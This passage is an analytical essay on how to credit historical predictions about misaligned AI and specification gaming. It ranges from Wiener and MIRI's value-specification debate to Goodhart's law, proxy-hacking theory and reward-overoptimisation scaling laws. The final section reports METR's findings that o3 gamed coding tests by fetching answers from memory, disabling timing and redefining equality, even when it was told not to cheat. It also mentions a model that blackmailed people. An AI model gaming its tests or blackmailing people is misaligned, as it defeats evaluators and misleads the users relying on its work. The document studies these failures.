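- the conditions under which it should happen, and any exceptions
- the severity
- the date of writing, and any date by which the author expected the failure
- what would have counted as the claim being false

An entry stays blank if the author did not supply the information for it. This takes some discipline, because a modern reader often knows the missing mechanism and fills it in without noticing. If a passage has two fair readings, both go on the sheet.

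### A firm claim and a vague one

Wiener wrote both sentences compared here. One is his 1964 claim about a learning machine set to win a war game. In the other, from an unprinted 1949 newspaper draft, he wrote that every degree of independence we give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

| Entry | The war game, 1964 | Independence and defiance, 1949 |
|---|---|---|
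| Kind of statement | Forecast with conditions ("will"), though the sentence introducing it has "may be expected to" | Warning ("possible") |
| System | A game-playing machine, especially one that learns | Any learning machine |
| Mechanism | It gives weight only to victory as the rules define it | Blank |
| Conditions | The definition of victory does not explicitly include survival | We give the machine some independence |
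| Severity | As bad as the extermination of its own side | Defiance of any size |
| Date | Preface signed 30 August 1963; no date for the event | Written in 1949; no date for the event |
| What would show it false | A machine rejects a higher-scoring plan because the plan would destroy its own side, although nobody put survival into the definition | Almost nothing |

The last entry for 1964 took the most work. To contradict Wiener, a machine has to find the suicidal plan and reject it even though it scores higher. A machine that plays badly does not contradict him, since he wrote that you will get victory "if you get anything at all". Neither does one that protects its cities because they earn points, or one that never finds the suicidal plan. A rejection would have been hard to observe in a large program, but a programmer in 1964 could have given a small program a safe plan and a suicidal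 plan that scored slightly higher, and seen which it chose.

"Explicitly" is the riskiest word in the sentence. If a machine studied thousands of games in which officers never sacrificed their own country, and learned to avoid doing so without any instruction, Wiener's claim as worded would be false. He might have replied that survival had become part of the machine's definition of victory. The reader should decide beforehand whether to allow that reply, because the decision determines how to count every later system that learns from human examples.

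The 1949 sentence fits a future in which learning machines start a war, one in which a single machine ignores a single order, and one in which no machine ever disobeys anybody, because Wiener described defiance only as possible. Only a proof that learning machines cannot disobey would contradict it. Firmer wording does not always make a claim easier to refute. Wiener also wrote in 1964 that a goal-seeking machine "will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it for that purpose". This would be false only if every machine not designed to seek our goals sought them anyway. It is good advice to an engineer, but Wiener can't earn credit for it as a prediction.

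### The historians' complaint

Historians of ideas have long warned against generous readings. The best-known warning is *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) by Quentin Skinner, who studies political thought. He described a "mythology of doctrines", in which historians expect each classic author to have held a view on every topic that later seemed important, and build one from scattered remarks if they have to. For example, the fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Commentators credited him with the doctrine of the separation of powers, although the thinking behind that doctrine began about two centuries after his death.

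Skinner proposed that we should not say an author meant something if he could never have been brought to accept it as a correct description of what he meant. Wiener's 1964 claim meets this test fairly well. In the same book, he calls a system a learning system if it adjusts itself to perform better by some "criterion of merit". Replacing "criterion" with "score" changes very little, and he would surely have accepted it. It would have been much harder to persuade him that his 1949 remark about defiance was about badly chosen scores.

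Georges Canguilhem, a French historian of science, attacked the idea of a precursor in a 1966 lecture. A precursor is supposed to have begun a line of inquiry that somebody else completed. Canguilhem thought that historians who enjoyed finding precursors usually had not checked that both thinkers were pursuing the same inquiry. In his view, these historians treated a thinker as if he had been working on the problems of a later time instead of those of his own.

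Writers who tell the same story may be making different claims, so we need to check what each one says about it. Wiener in 1964, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in a 2017 talk, and the essay *AIs as Modern Genies* all use the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house. In Wiener's telling, the boy nearly drowns because he has forgotten the words that stop the broom, which is a failure of control. Soares used the Disney version, and his first explanation was that the broom's objective left out most of what its master cared about. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the story is partly about hubris, the belief that you can control the world by describing what you want. Wiener also says that magic in such tales is literal-minded, so his view was closer to Soares's than his account of the broom alone suggests.

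Neither historian showed that anticipation never happens. Skinner's rule limits what we can say an author meant. Once we have settled what the author meant, we can still ask whether the author was right.

### The patent examiner's test

Patent examiners regularly face a similar question, because nobody can validly patent an invention that an earlier document disclosed. Lawyers say that such a document "anticipates" the invention. To qualify, that one document must disclose every element of the invention and enable a skilled person to make it without excessive experiment. In 1972 an English court said that a signpost towards the invention is not enough, and that the earlier inventor must have planted a flag at the destination.

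Two parts of this are useful here. The single-document rule stops a reader from combining the mechanism in one text with the severity in another and crediting an author with a prediction that appears in neither. Listing the elements also shows how much the result depends on who writes the list. In the case of Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaners, suppose the elements are a score for dirt collected, a cleaner that empties out dirt it has already collected, and a cleaner that collects the same dirt again. The 1995 footnote then does not anticipate the 2010 example, because the earlier cleaner brings its dirt in from outside. If the middle element is instead "a cleaner that supplies its own dirt", the footnote anticipates the example completely. A patent applicant has to give the examiner a written list of elements, but later events in AI come with no such list, so the person making the comparison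 writes it, usually after seeing both texts.

The comparison with patent law fails in other ways. In American law a document can anticipate a feature that its author never noticed, as long as the feature necessarily results from what the document describes. That makes sense if the aim is to stop people from patenting what the public already has, but nobody can foresee a thing without noticing it. Enablement does not apply directly either. An engineer can foresee how a bridge will fall without being able to build one, and Wiener could not have told anybody how to build his war machine. A fairer requirement is that a competent programmer of the time could have used the passage to find a fault in a real score. The 1949 sentence fails this requirement because it gives a programmer nothing to check. Wiener's 1964 sentence meets it, since a programmer could check whether the definition of victory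 mentions survival.

Judging foresight also differs from examining a patent application because a forecaster can state every element correctly and still have been guessing. A patent examiner checks whether the earlier document disclosed the invention and never has to ask whether luck was involved.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, and people have argued since then about whether it counts against older claims by Soares and his MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger. The popular version of the argument is that they expected machines to have trouble understanding human values, and that they were wrong because GPT-4 understands them quite well.

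People often attribute this charge to Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), but he now opens the post by denying that he is making it. He distinguishes understanding values from specifying them. A machine that merely understands our values might lie about them or keep quiet. A specification is a function that people can consult for the value of any outcome and could, in principle, connect to a machine that maximises it. Barnett argues that MIRI expected trouble both in producing such a function and in getting a machine to care about it. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions and usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say. He takes this as evidence that producing the function is easier than MIRI had thought, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anything.

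Soares, whom Barnett quotes, remembered the history differently. As he remembered it, people had always assumed that an AI could read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what they value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky and Bensinger took the same position.

There are three claims to look for in the old texts: that a machine would not understand human values, that people would struggle to specify them, and that people would struggle to make a machine care about them. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the text at the centre of the argument, Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and that you own an Outcome Pump, which uses a small time machine to reset time until the outcome you specified occurs. It does not take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and tell it to favour futures in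 which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air, away from the centre of the building.

You could forbid explosions, but then she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each fix rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, so the wish grows into an enormous table of your judgements about every possible future. If futures differed in only 20 yes-or-no respects, such as whether she is burned and whether the family dog survives, the table would need 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million. A rule might be shorter than the table, but Yudkowsky argues that even the shortest complete description of a person's judgements is long. (The length of the shortest description is called Kolmogorov complexity.) He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

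This is an argument that specifying values is hard. It is not evidence that Yudkowsky expected intelligent machines to misunderstand us, because he gave the pump no intelligence. In May 2024 he added a note saying that the essay is about the complexity of human values, which matters for what we have to get a superintelligence to want, not for what it could understand. He is right about that, but he also wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". That is true of the pump but not of the whole essay, which begins by sorting genies by how safe, powerful and intelligent they are. One commenter on the essay assumed that its lessons applied to AI.

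Other texts from the period refute the popular charge. In his 2006 argument with Hibbard, Yudkowsky had already distinguished between a machine's ability to tell smileys from faces and its tendency to put them in different classes. Barnett himself quotes a 2013 essay in which Bensinger writes that the programmers' imperfect understanding would go on driving a superintelligence "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". MIRI's 2017 research agenda states that it is not sufficient for a system to be intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals.

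But the same texts support Barnett on specification. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed" and that the formal specification might fit human intentions badly. He adds that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", so he assumes that the model exists and that the difficulty is getting something usable out of it. In the 2017 talk he said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the maximising machinery to the result. He later remembered the hard part as making the machine care, which leaves out the design of the learning process. One reviewer of Barnett's post, writing as a member of the same online community, also recalled that in 2007 "we" thought it would be impossible to extract approximate human values safely in a convenient form.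 This is only a recollection, but it counts against the reviewer's own side.

### What GPT-4 counts against

GPT-4 does not refute *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, because if it contains a fair copy of human judgement, that copy is stored in an enormous collection of numbers and is not short. Readers often inferred that because the description is long, people would have great trouble producing it. GPT-4's success weakens that inference, since it acquired its moral judgements in training and nobody wrote them out by hand. MIRI's 2017 agenda had allowed for something like this. It called writing out people's intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", but compared the task to recognising cats in pictures, where nobody can write the rule but a machine can learn it from examples.

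How strongly GPT-4 counts against the specification claim depends on how good the specified function must be. Barnett's standard is a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, and he argues that the 2007 essay required no more, because it refers to the judgements "you would make". But he also describes the problem as finding a function that a machine can optimise safely, which is harder. Suppose a judge badly overrates one outcome in a million. Somebody who asks about 100 everyday outcomes has a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. An optimiser that searches a billion outcomes will encounter about 1,000 overrated ones, and it picks whichever outcome scores highest. GPT-4's ordinary good sense is therefore strong evidence that it would judge the 100 everyday outcomes well, but weak evidence that a machine could safely optimise its judgements over a billion.

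The claim about timing is separate. In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believed this would expect machines to understand language only shortly before they became overwhelmingly powerful, too late for anyone to use that understanding to make them safe. Barnett suspects that this is partly why specification looked so hard. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and called this an update to some of their models. They were therefore wrong about when AI would handle language well, which is a different mistake from the one in the popular charge. The original remark compared the interval between understanding language and controlling the Earth's destiny to the few decades between a computer's first legal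 game of chess and its defeat of grandmasters, so the prediction may still come true.

A year after his post, Barnett restated his point in broader terms. He described a common belief around 2015, particularly on the website LessWrong, that people would give an AI a specific goal and it would follow that goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme. This version is clearer than the original, and it specifies how language models should have behaved if the belief applied to them. But Barnett now attributes the belief to a community instead of three named people, so no single text can confirm that anyone held it in that form.

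### The charge of unfalsifiability

The argument widened in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that its authors had failed to predict language models that were easy to make friendly, and then insisted that their theory had always been compatible with them. Either they were reinterpreting their old claims or the claims had been vague from the start, and the three critics thought it made no difference which. (The critics run Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that people accuse their own work of endangering the world.)

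Dated texts can settle the matter one claim at a time. On understanding, Yudkowsky and his colleagues have not reinterpreted their claims, since they already denied the popular version in 2006 and 2013. On specification, Soares's later summary is narrower than what he wrote at the time. The charge of vagueness is strongest on caring. The old texts say that a machine could know what we want without wanting it, but not which observations, short of a superintelligence that behaves well, would show that the problem was easier than expected.

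The 2025 book makes that entry on the sheet harder to fill in. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since generosity and a plan to poison everyone would look alike. The comparison is not quite fair, because we know a lot about why people bake for each other and have never met a coworker who was trained specifically to seem generous. But if friendly behaviour does not count against the claim, Yudkowsky and Soares need to name something else that would. In an appendix they cite supporting evidence, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and another that blackmailed people. The critics reply that these are recognisably human faults and so are evidence against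 alien motives. Unless the sheet is filled in beforehand, both sides can count the same cheating model as evidence for their view.

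## Establishing what was already common knowledge

An old claim about machines deserves little credit for foresight if nearly every informed person of the time would have agreed with it. Similarly, correctly forecasting a dry day in the Sahara is little evidence of skill, because that forecast is almost always right.

To estimate what people already expected, we need texts written before the claim, because hindsight bias distorts later recollections. Textbooks and critics' replies both help. Samuel's reply to Wiener shows that a leading programmer could read Wiener's 1960 argument and think it was wrong. Precautions are also good evidence, since people rarely guard against something they do not expect.

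The estimate depends on who counts as informed, because a personnel manager and a programmer knew different things. It also depends on the date. Most of the famous sayings about bad measures come from the 1970s, so they can reduce the credit due to a 1995 textbook but not to Wiener in 1960.

### Wishes that come true

The oldest sources are folk tales. Midas could not eat because he wished for a golden touch without thinking to make the obvious exception for food. In Goethe's 1797 poem, the sorcerer's apprentice cannot stop his enchanted broom from fetching water, so he splits it with an axe, and both halves continue fetching water. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200 and receive exactly that sum as compensation from their son's employer after the factory's machinery kills him.

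Jacobs's story is the closest to specification gaming, because the couple get what they asked for in a way they would have forbidden. The broom better illustrates Wiener's worry about correcting a machine in time. Wiener did not claim to have invented the general idea, and wrote in *God and Golem* that his ethical theme was closely connected with "a great body of human tradition and human legend".

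These tales show that the pattern was familiar, but not that people would have applied it to machines. Readers usually take Midas as a lesson about greed, and the holy man who enchanted the monkey's paw wanted to teach people not to interfere with fate. Someone could know all three stories well and still not expect a checkers program to follow the same pattern.

### Measures of people's work

People who studied organisations had better evidence. According to *Holding accountability to account*, Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon concluded in 1938 that numerical measures were mostly inappropriate for city services, which had several purposes that were hard to define. Simon later helped found artificial intelligence, so at least one of the field's pioneers had thought about this problem before any AI programs existed.

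V. F. Ridgway collected examples in a short 1956 paper. The accounting professor James R. Martin's summary of it, *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, describes interviewers at a public employment office whose managers judged them by how many interviews they held. The interviewers held quick interviews and found very few people jobs. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked easy cases as the month ended and left urgent ones waiting.

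Ridgway also considered remedies. Using several measures at once leaves each worker to guess how much of one is worth giving up for another. Combining them into a single weighted score solves that problem, but when the US Air Force tried it, morale fell and crews became antagonistic towards each other. He called measurement useful but warned that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease". Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”* traces that slogan to his paper. If so, managers now argue for measurement with a slogan that came from a warning about it.

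Ridgway also had predecessors. *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, the website Psychsafety's note on Ridgway's paper, mentions a study of Soviet managers that Joseph Berliner had published in the same journal a few months earlier. It adds that later reviews pair Ridgway with works from 1940 and 1952.

Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known name in his 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. He argued that many organisations reward the behaviour they want to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for publishing research.

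Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, disagreed that this was always folly. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that under certain conditions a sophisticated organisation needs to reward one while hoping for the other. So even specialists generally expected mismatched rewards to cause trouble often, but not always.

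The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated the problem as a pair of "pessimistic laws" in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes: the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. He claimed only that the laws held for "at least" the United States and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes are good. In one, some police forces were under pressure to solve a high proportion of crimes, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

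In one case of specification gaming by humans, schools in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When people objected, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test.

### Goodhart's remark and the later slogan

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the remark that became Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976. According to a bibliography from the bank, his paper on British monetary management contains the first reference to the law.

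*Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of a first-person account evidently by Goodhart, explains what prompted the law. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each chose the measure of money whose relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

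Suppose a country's annual spending has for years been three times the amount held in ordinary bank accounts. The central bank restricts these accounts to reduce spending, but customers move money into a new kind of account and spend as much as before. Spending is now four times the amount in ordinary accounts. The bank can still measure that amount accurately, but it is no longer a good guide to spending.

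The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper about British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000) notes in a page about the law that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her version applies to any measure and drops Goodhart's "tend to", so a single target that remained a good measure would refute it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that people have widened the law so far that it may no longer be clear what the term means.

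Goodhart's original line fits the flipped Lego block quite well, since the height of the block's bottom face stopped indicating a finished stack once the arm optimised that height. But Goodhart was not predicting how optimisers in general would behave. He called it a "humorous, throwaway" line, based on "limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

### Independent discovery and copying

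If several people made the same claim, it matters whether each worked it out alone. The sociologist Robert Merton, who also wrote the 1940 work that reviewers pair with Ridgway's, argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. Once the necessary knowledge is available and enough people are working on a problem, somebody will probably solve it, and often more than one person will. Merton noted that others had already discovered this theory several times.

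When several people discover an idea independently, it was probably within reach of informed people. That raises the expectation that an informed person would have had the idea, and lowers the credit due to each discoverer. Copied predictions show only that people read the first author, so a reader should count a prediction and its copies as one.

A citation is the simplest way to detect copying. Campbell's paper cites Ridgway's, so the two are not independent. But the lack of a citation is only weak evidence of independence, because people forget where they heard things.

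The next step is to compare examples, because two authors can easily reach the same general idea separately but are unlikely to invent the same odd detail. Ridgway and Campbell both describe an employment office that judged its staff by the number of people they saw. Campbell took this case from the sociologist Peter Blau, and Ridgway's version probably comes from Blau's research too, so counting it as two offices would overstate the evidence. Shared mistakes and omissions are equally good evidence of a common source. For example, later accounts of Eurisko repeat Johnson's wording and leave out Lenat's remedy.

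Authors who work independently can also share a source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both had read Thomas Malthus on population. Similarly, two writers on AI who compare a machine to a literal-minded genie may never have read each other, but they could both have got the comparison from the same children's book.

Finally, the later author must have been able to see the earlier text, which few people could in the case of Wiener's 1949 draft.

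By these tests, Goodhart and Campbell look independent. They worked in different fields and used different examples, and Manheim says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018) that they noticed the problem independently. Campbell was probably first, because versions of his law date from 1969. Strathern got the idea from Hoskin, who was explicitly discussing Goodhart's law, so the statements by Goodhart, Hoskin and Strathern count as one discovery. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer, and he credited that idea to Merton.

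### What was different about machines

In the studies of organisations, somebody always had a reason to distort the measure. The interviewers wanted a good appraisal and the contractors wanted to be paid. They presumably understood what their employers meant, so an employer could appeal to their conscience or dismiss them. A simple learning program has no such interests and does not know what its designer meant. It repeats whatever scored well because its designer built it to.

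The folk tales are a better guide to machines than Ridgway, whose readers might therefore have expected machines to be better than people, since a machine has no career to protect and no reason to cheat. The broom has no motive either, and it still does harm. Wiener's contribution was to apply the tales' idea that magic carries out orders literally to a kind of machine that engineers were beginning to build. Boettger and Greer's defence of mismatched rewards also seems much weaker for such a machine. Professors who care about teaching may still teach well at a university that rewards only research, but if a program optimises only its score, nothing else leads it to do what its designer hoped for.

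The loopholes were different too. Campbell mentions Soviet factories that made only their largest nails when officials judged output by weight, and only their smallest when officials judged it by number. Any manager could have thought of this, but it is hard to imagine anyone deliberately pulling on a landing aircraft so hard that the computer recorded no force. Neither the tales nor the management studies gave people much reason to expect loopholes like that one. Wiener had not explained why a program without common sense would find them, but Lenat did in 1983.

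Wiener's clearest addition was speed. Campbell hoped that watchdogs would catch the corruption of measures, as an outside evaluator had in Texarkana. Watchdogs can do this when people take weeks or months to game a measure, but not when a machine is as fast as the one Wiener described.

### What the experimenters expected

Nearly every educated adult has heard of Midas or of a genie who grants wishes too literally, yet researchers kept being surprised by their own programs. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as seeing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected, whether the expectation came from intuition, experience or theory. They warn that hindsight bias leads readers to underrate this surprise, since most of the tricks are easy to understand once explained. They consider the experimenters well placed to report their own surprise.

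The collection consists of surprises, so it can show that people who knew the general idea were sometimes surprised, but not how often. The repeated failures are more convincing because Krcah and Ofria knew far more than the general idea. Each had just watched evolution exploit one measure or test when it exploited the replacement.

They could have been surprised even if they knew their scores were flawed. Suppose a designer is 90 per cent sure that evolution will exploit exactly one of 50 flaws in her score, and considers each flaw equally likely. She should give any particular flaw a probability of only 1.8 per cent, so the one it exploits will probably surprise her, even though she expected it to exploit one. Lehman and colleagues add that the outcomes of many programs can't be predicted without running them.

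The background expectation therefore depends heavily on how specific the claim is. The estimates below are rough. In them, "specialists" means people who evolved programs or trained agents using rewards.

| Claim | In 1960 | In 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| People will distort a measure that their jobs depend on | High, after Ridgway and others | Very high |
| A machine may satisfy a badly stated goal and defeat its purpose | Uncertain; Samuel attacked Wiener's article without addressing this | High among specialists, lower elsewhere |
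| It may do so in a way its designers never considered | Disputed; Samuel wrote that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in | High among specialists |
| One particular program will exploit one particular flaw | Very low | Very low, unless someone had seen a similar case |

Wiener's general claim about machines therefore earns more credit than it would have in 2000, when Sims had already written that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit certain bugs. An author who correctly named the flaw in a real program before anyone ran it would deserve much more credit in either year. Russell and Norvig's 1995 footnote names its loophole exactly, but they invented both the cleaner and the loophole, so they were not predicting how a real program would fail.

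## Recording what happened after 2012

In the first years after 2012, people recorded specification gaming much as Sims and Feldt had, by describing individual surprising programs. Later, researchers began to measure how often it happened and how much it reduced performance on the intended goal. A full record of an outcome includes the designers' goal, the score they used, the number of runs and how gaming was looked for. Most of the early records leave out the number of runs and how gaming was looked for.

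### The boat that circled for points

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

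Clark and Amodei reported the boat's behavior promptly and first-hand, so there is little doubt that it happened. The fault was the same as with the 1998 bicycle: the agent could repeatedly collect a reward for partial progress. But Clark and Amodei described one game from a larger set and did not say how many of the others caused no trouble, so we cannot infer from this case how common such failures were.

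Other cases from these years involved faulty simulators. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Six months before the post about the boat, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had argued that these failures had general causes and were not just blunders by individual designers. They listed six:

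- The agent sees only part of what matters. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
- Complicated systems have more bugs to exploit.
- A score for an abstract idea usually has to come from a trained network, which may give some strange inputs absurdly high marks.
- A proxy may stop tracking the goal under strong optimisation. A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies can pour bleach down the drain.
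- A score can feed on itself, as when a website prints popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- Something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent may be able to reach it.

Amodei and colleagues expected gaming to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. This forecast is another claim to test rather than an outcome. Neither it nor the similar forecast that Krakovna and colleagues made in 2020 included a date or a measure.

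### Proxies that nobody could game

Better scores would have kept the boat on its course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe to optimise no matter how the search proceeds. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π can expect and J₂(π) for its expected score on the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

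J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so this proxy is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, provided that the robot's plan for each room is either to clean it or to leave it. The proxy may give different scores to plans that the owner values equally, or the same score to plans that the owner values differently, but it never scores a worse plan above a better one.

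That changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant and ranks nothing. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.)

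The proof is short for an agent that may pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. If the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. The agent can mix these two, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Every policy does as well as some mixture on the proxy and as well as some mixture, possibly a different one, on the true reward. If a policy matches λ = 0.7 on the proxy but λ = 0.3 on the true reward, the mixture with λ = 0.5 does worse than that policy on the proxy and better on the true reward, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, every policy must therefore have the same λ on both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. The same result holds for agents that choose afresh in each state, but the proof is harder.

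Considering only a finite list of policies helps, because for any such list with some variety in it, at least one proxy is unhackable without being constant or a copy of the true ranking. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies with very little randomness, does not help.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of policies even if the difference between them is tiny or no search would ever find them. It also counts policies that are excellent but score badly on the proxy, although they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical but notes its strictness. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition would apply only to proxies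 that were reasonable to begin with, and would require the true reward to fall below a set level.

The theorem therefore makes it fairly safe to say that a given proxy has a loophole somewhere, but it does not establish that a machine will find the loophole or that the loophole will do much harm. One early count comes from 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues summarise. Pan's team wrote proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to gaming in five. Because the team wrote the proxies to look for gaming, five in nine is not the rate for scores that designers write in good faith.

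### How much the true score falls

Developers of language models can't score a conversation by counting targets, so they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. They then optimise the language model for the reward model's score, which is a proxy for what people think of the answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and recorded how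 the gold model scored the results.

One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimisation. They measured how far this moves the model's answers from where they started by d, the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, and found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is how fast the gold score rises at first and β is how quickly the gains wear off. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the answer with the highest proxy score from about 150 gives a gold score of 1.00. Picking from 1,000 gives 0.95, and picking from 60,000 gives only 0.66, even though that answer has the highest proxy score of the three.

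Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which they call "a true advance prediction". Few claims about specification gaming have met that standard. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd.

Reward models with more parameters or more data were more resistant to over-optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, which surprised the researchers.

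Others have since found the same effect elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in some newer training methods that use people's choices directly, without a separate reward model. It also reports that correcting for the length of answers does not fix the problem and may make it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposed a new formula, which accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. All three groups used a language model as the judge, so they measured how far a proxy departs from another model's opinion, which may differ from how far it departs from people's opinions.

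### Language models that gamed their tests

By 2025 language models could write and run programs, and some of them gamed the tests that people set. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, published the most detailed early figures. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3, an OpenAI model. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a certain calculation. Its program found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. The program also disabled the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so it appeared to run almost instantly. On another task, o3 redefined the test for equality so that any answer would match the right one.

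How often o3 did this depended heavily on the task. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, METR found gaming in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent, and on one task o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that gaming was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function. But those tasks were also harder and ran on different supporting software, and METR did not determine how much each factor contributed.

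The true rates were probably higher. METR detected cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they found five cases in total, and each method missed at least one of the five.

The boat had no idea what a race was, whereas o3 could describe what its users wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Being told what to do made little difference either. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, reprints the results:

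| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to game the score |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is two runs, which could easily be chance.

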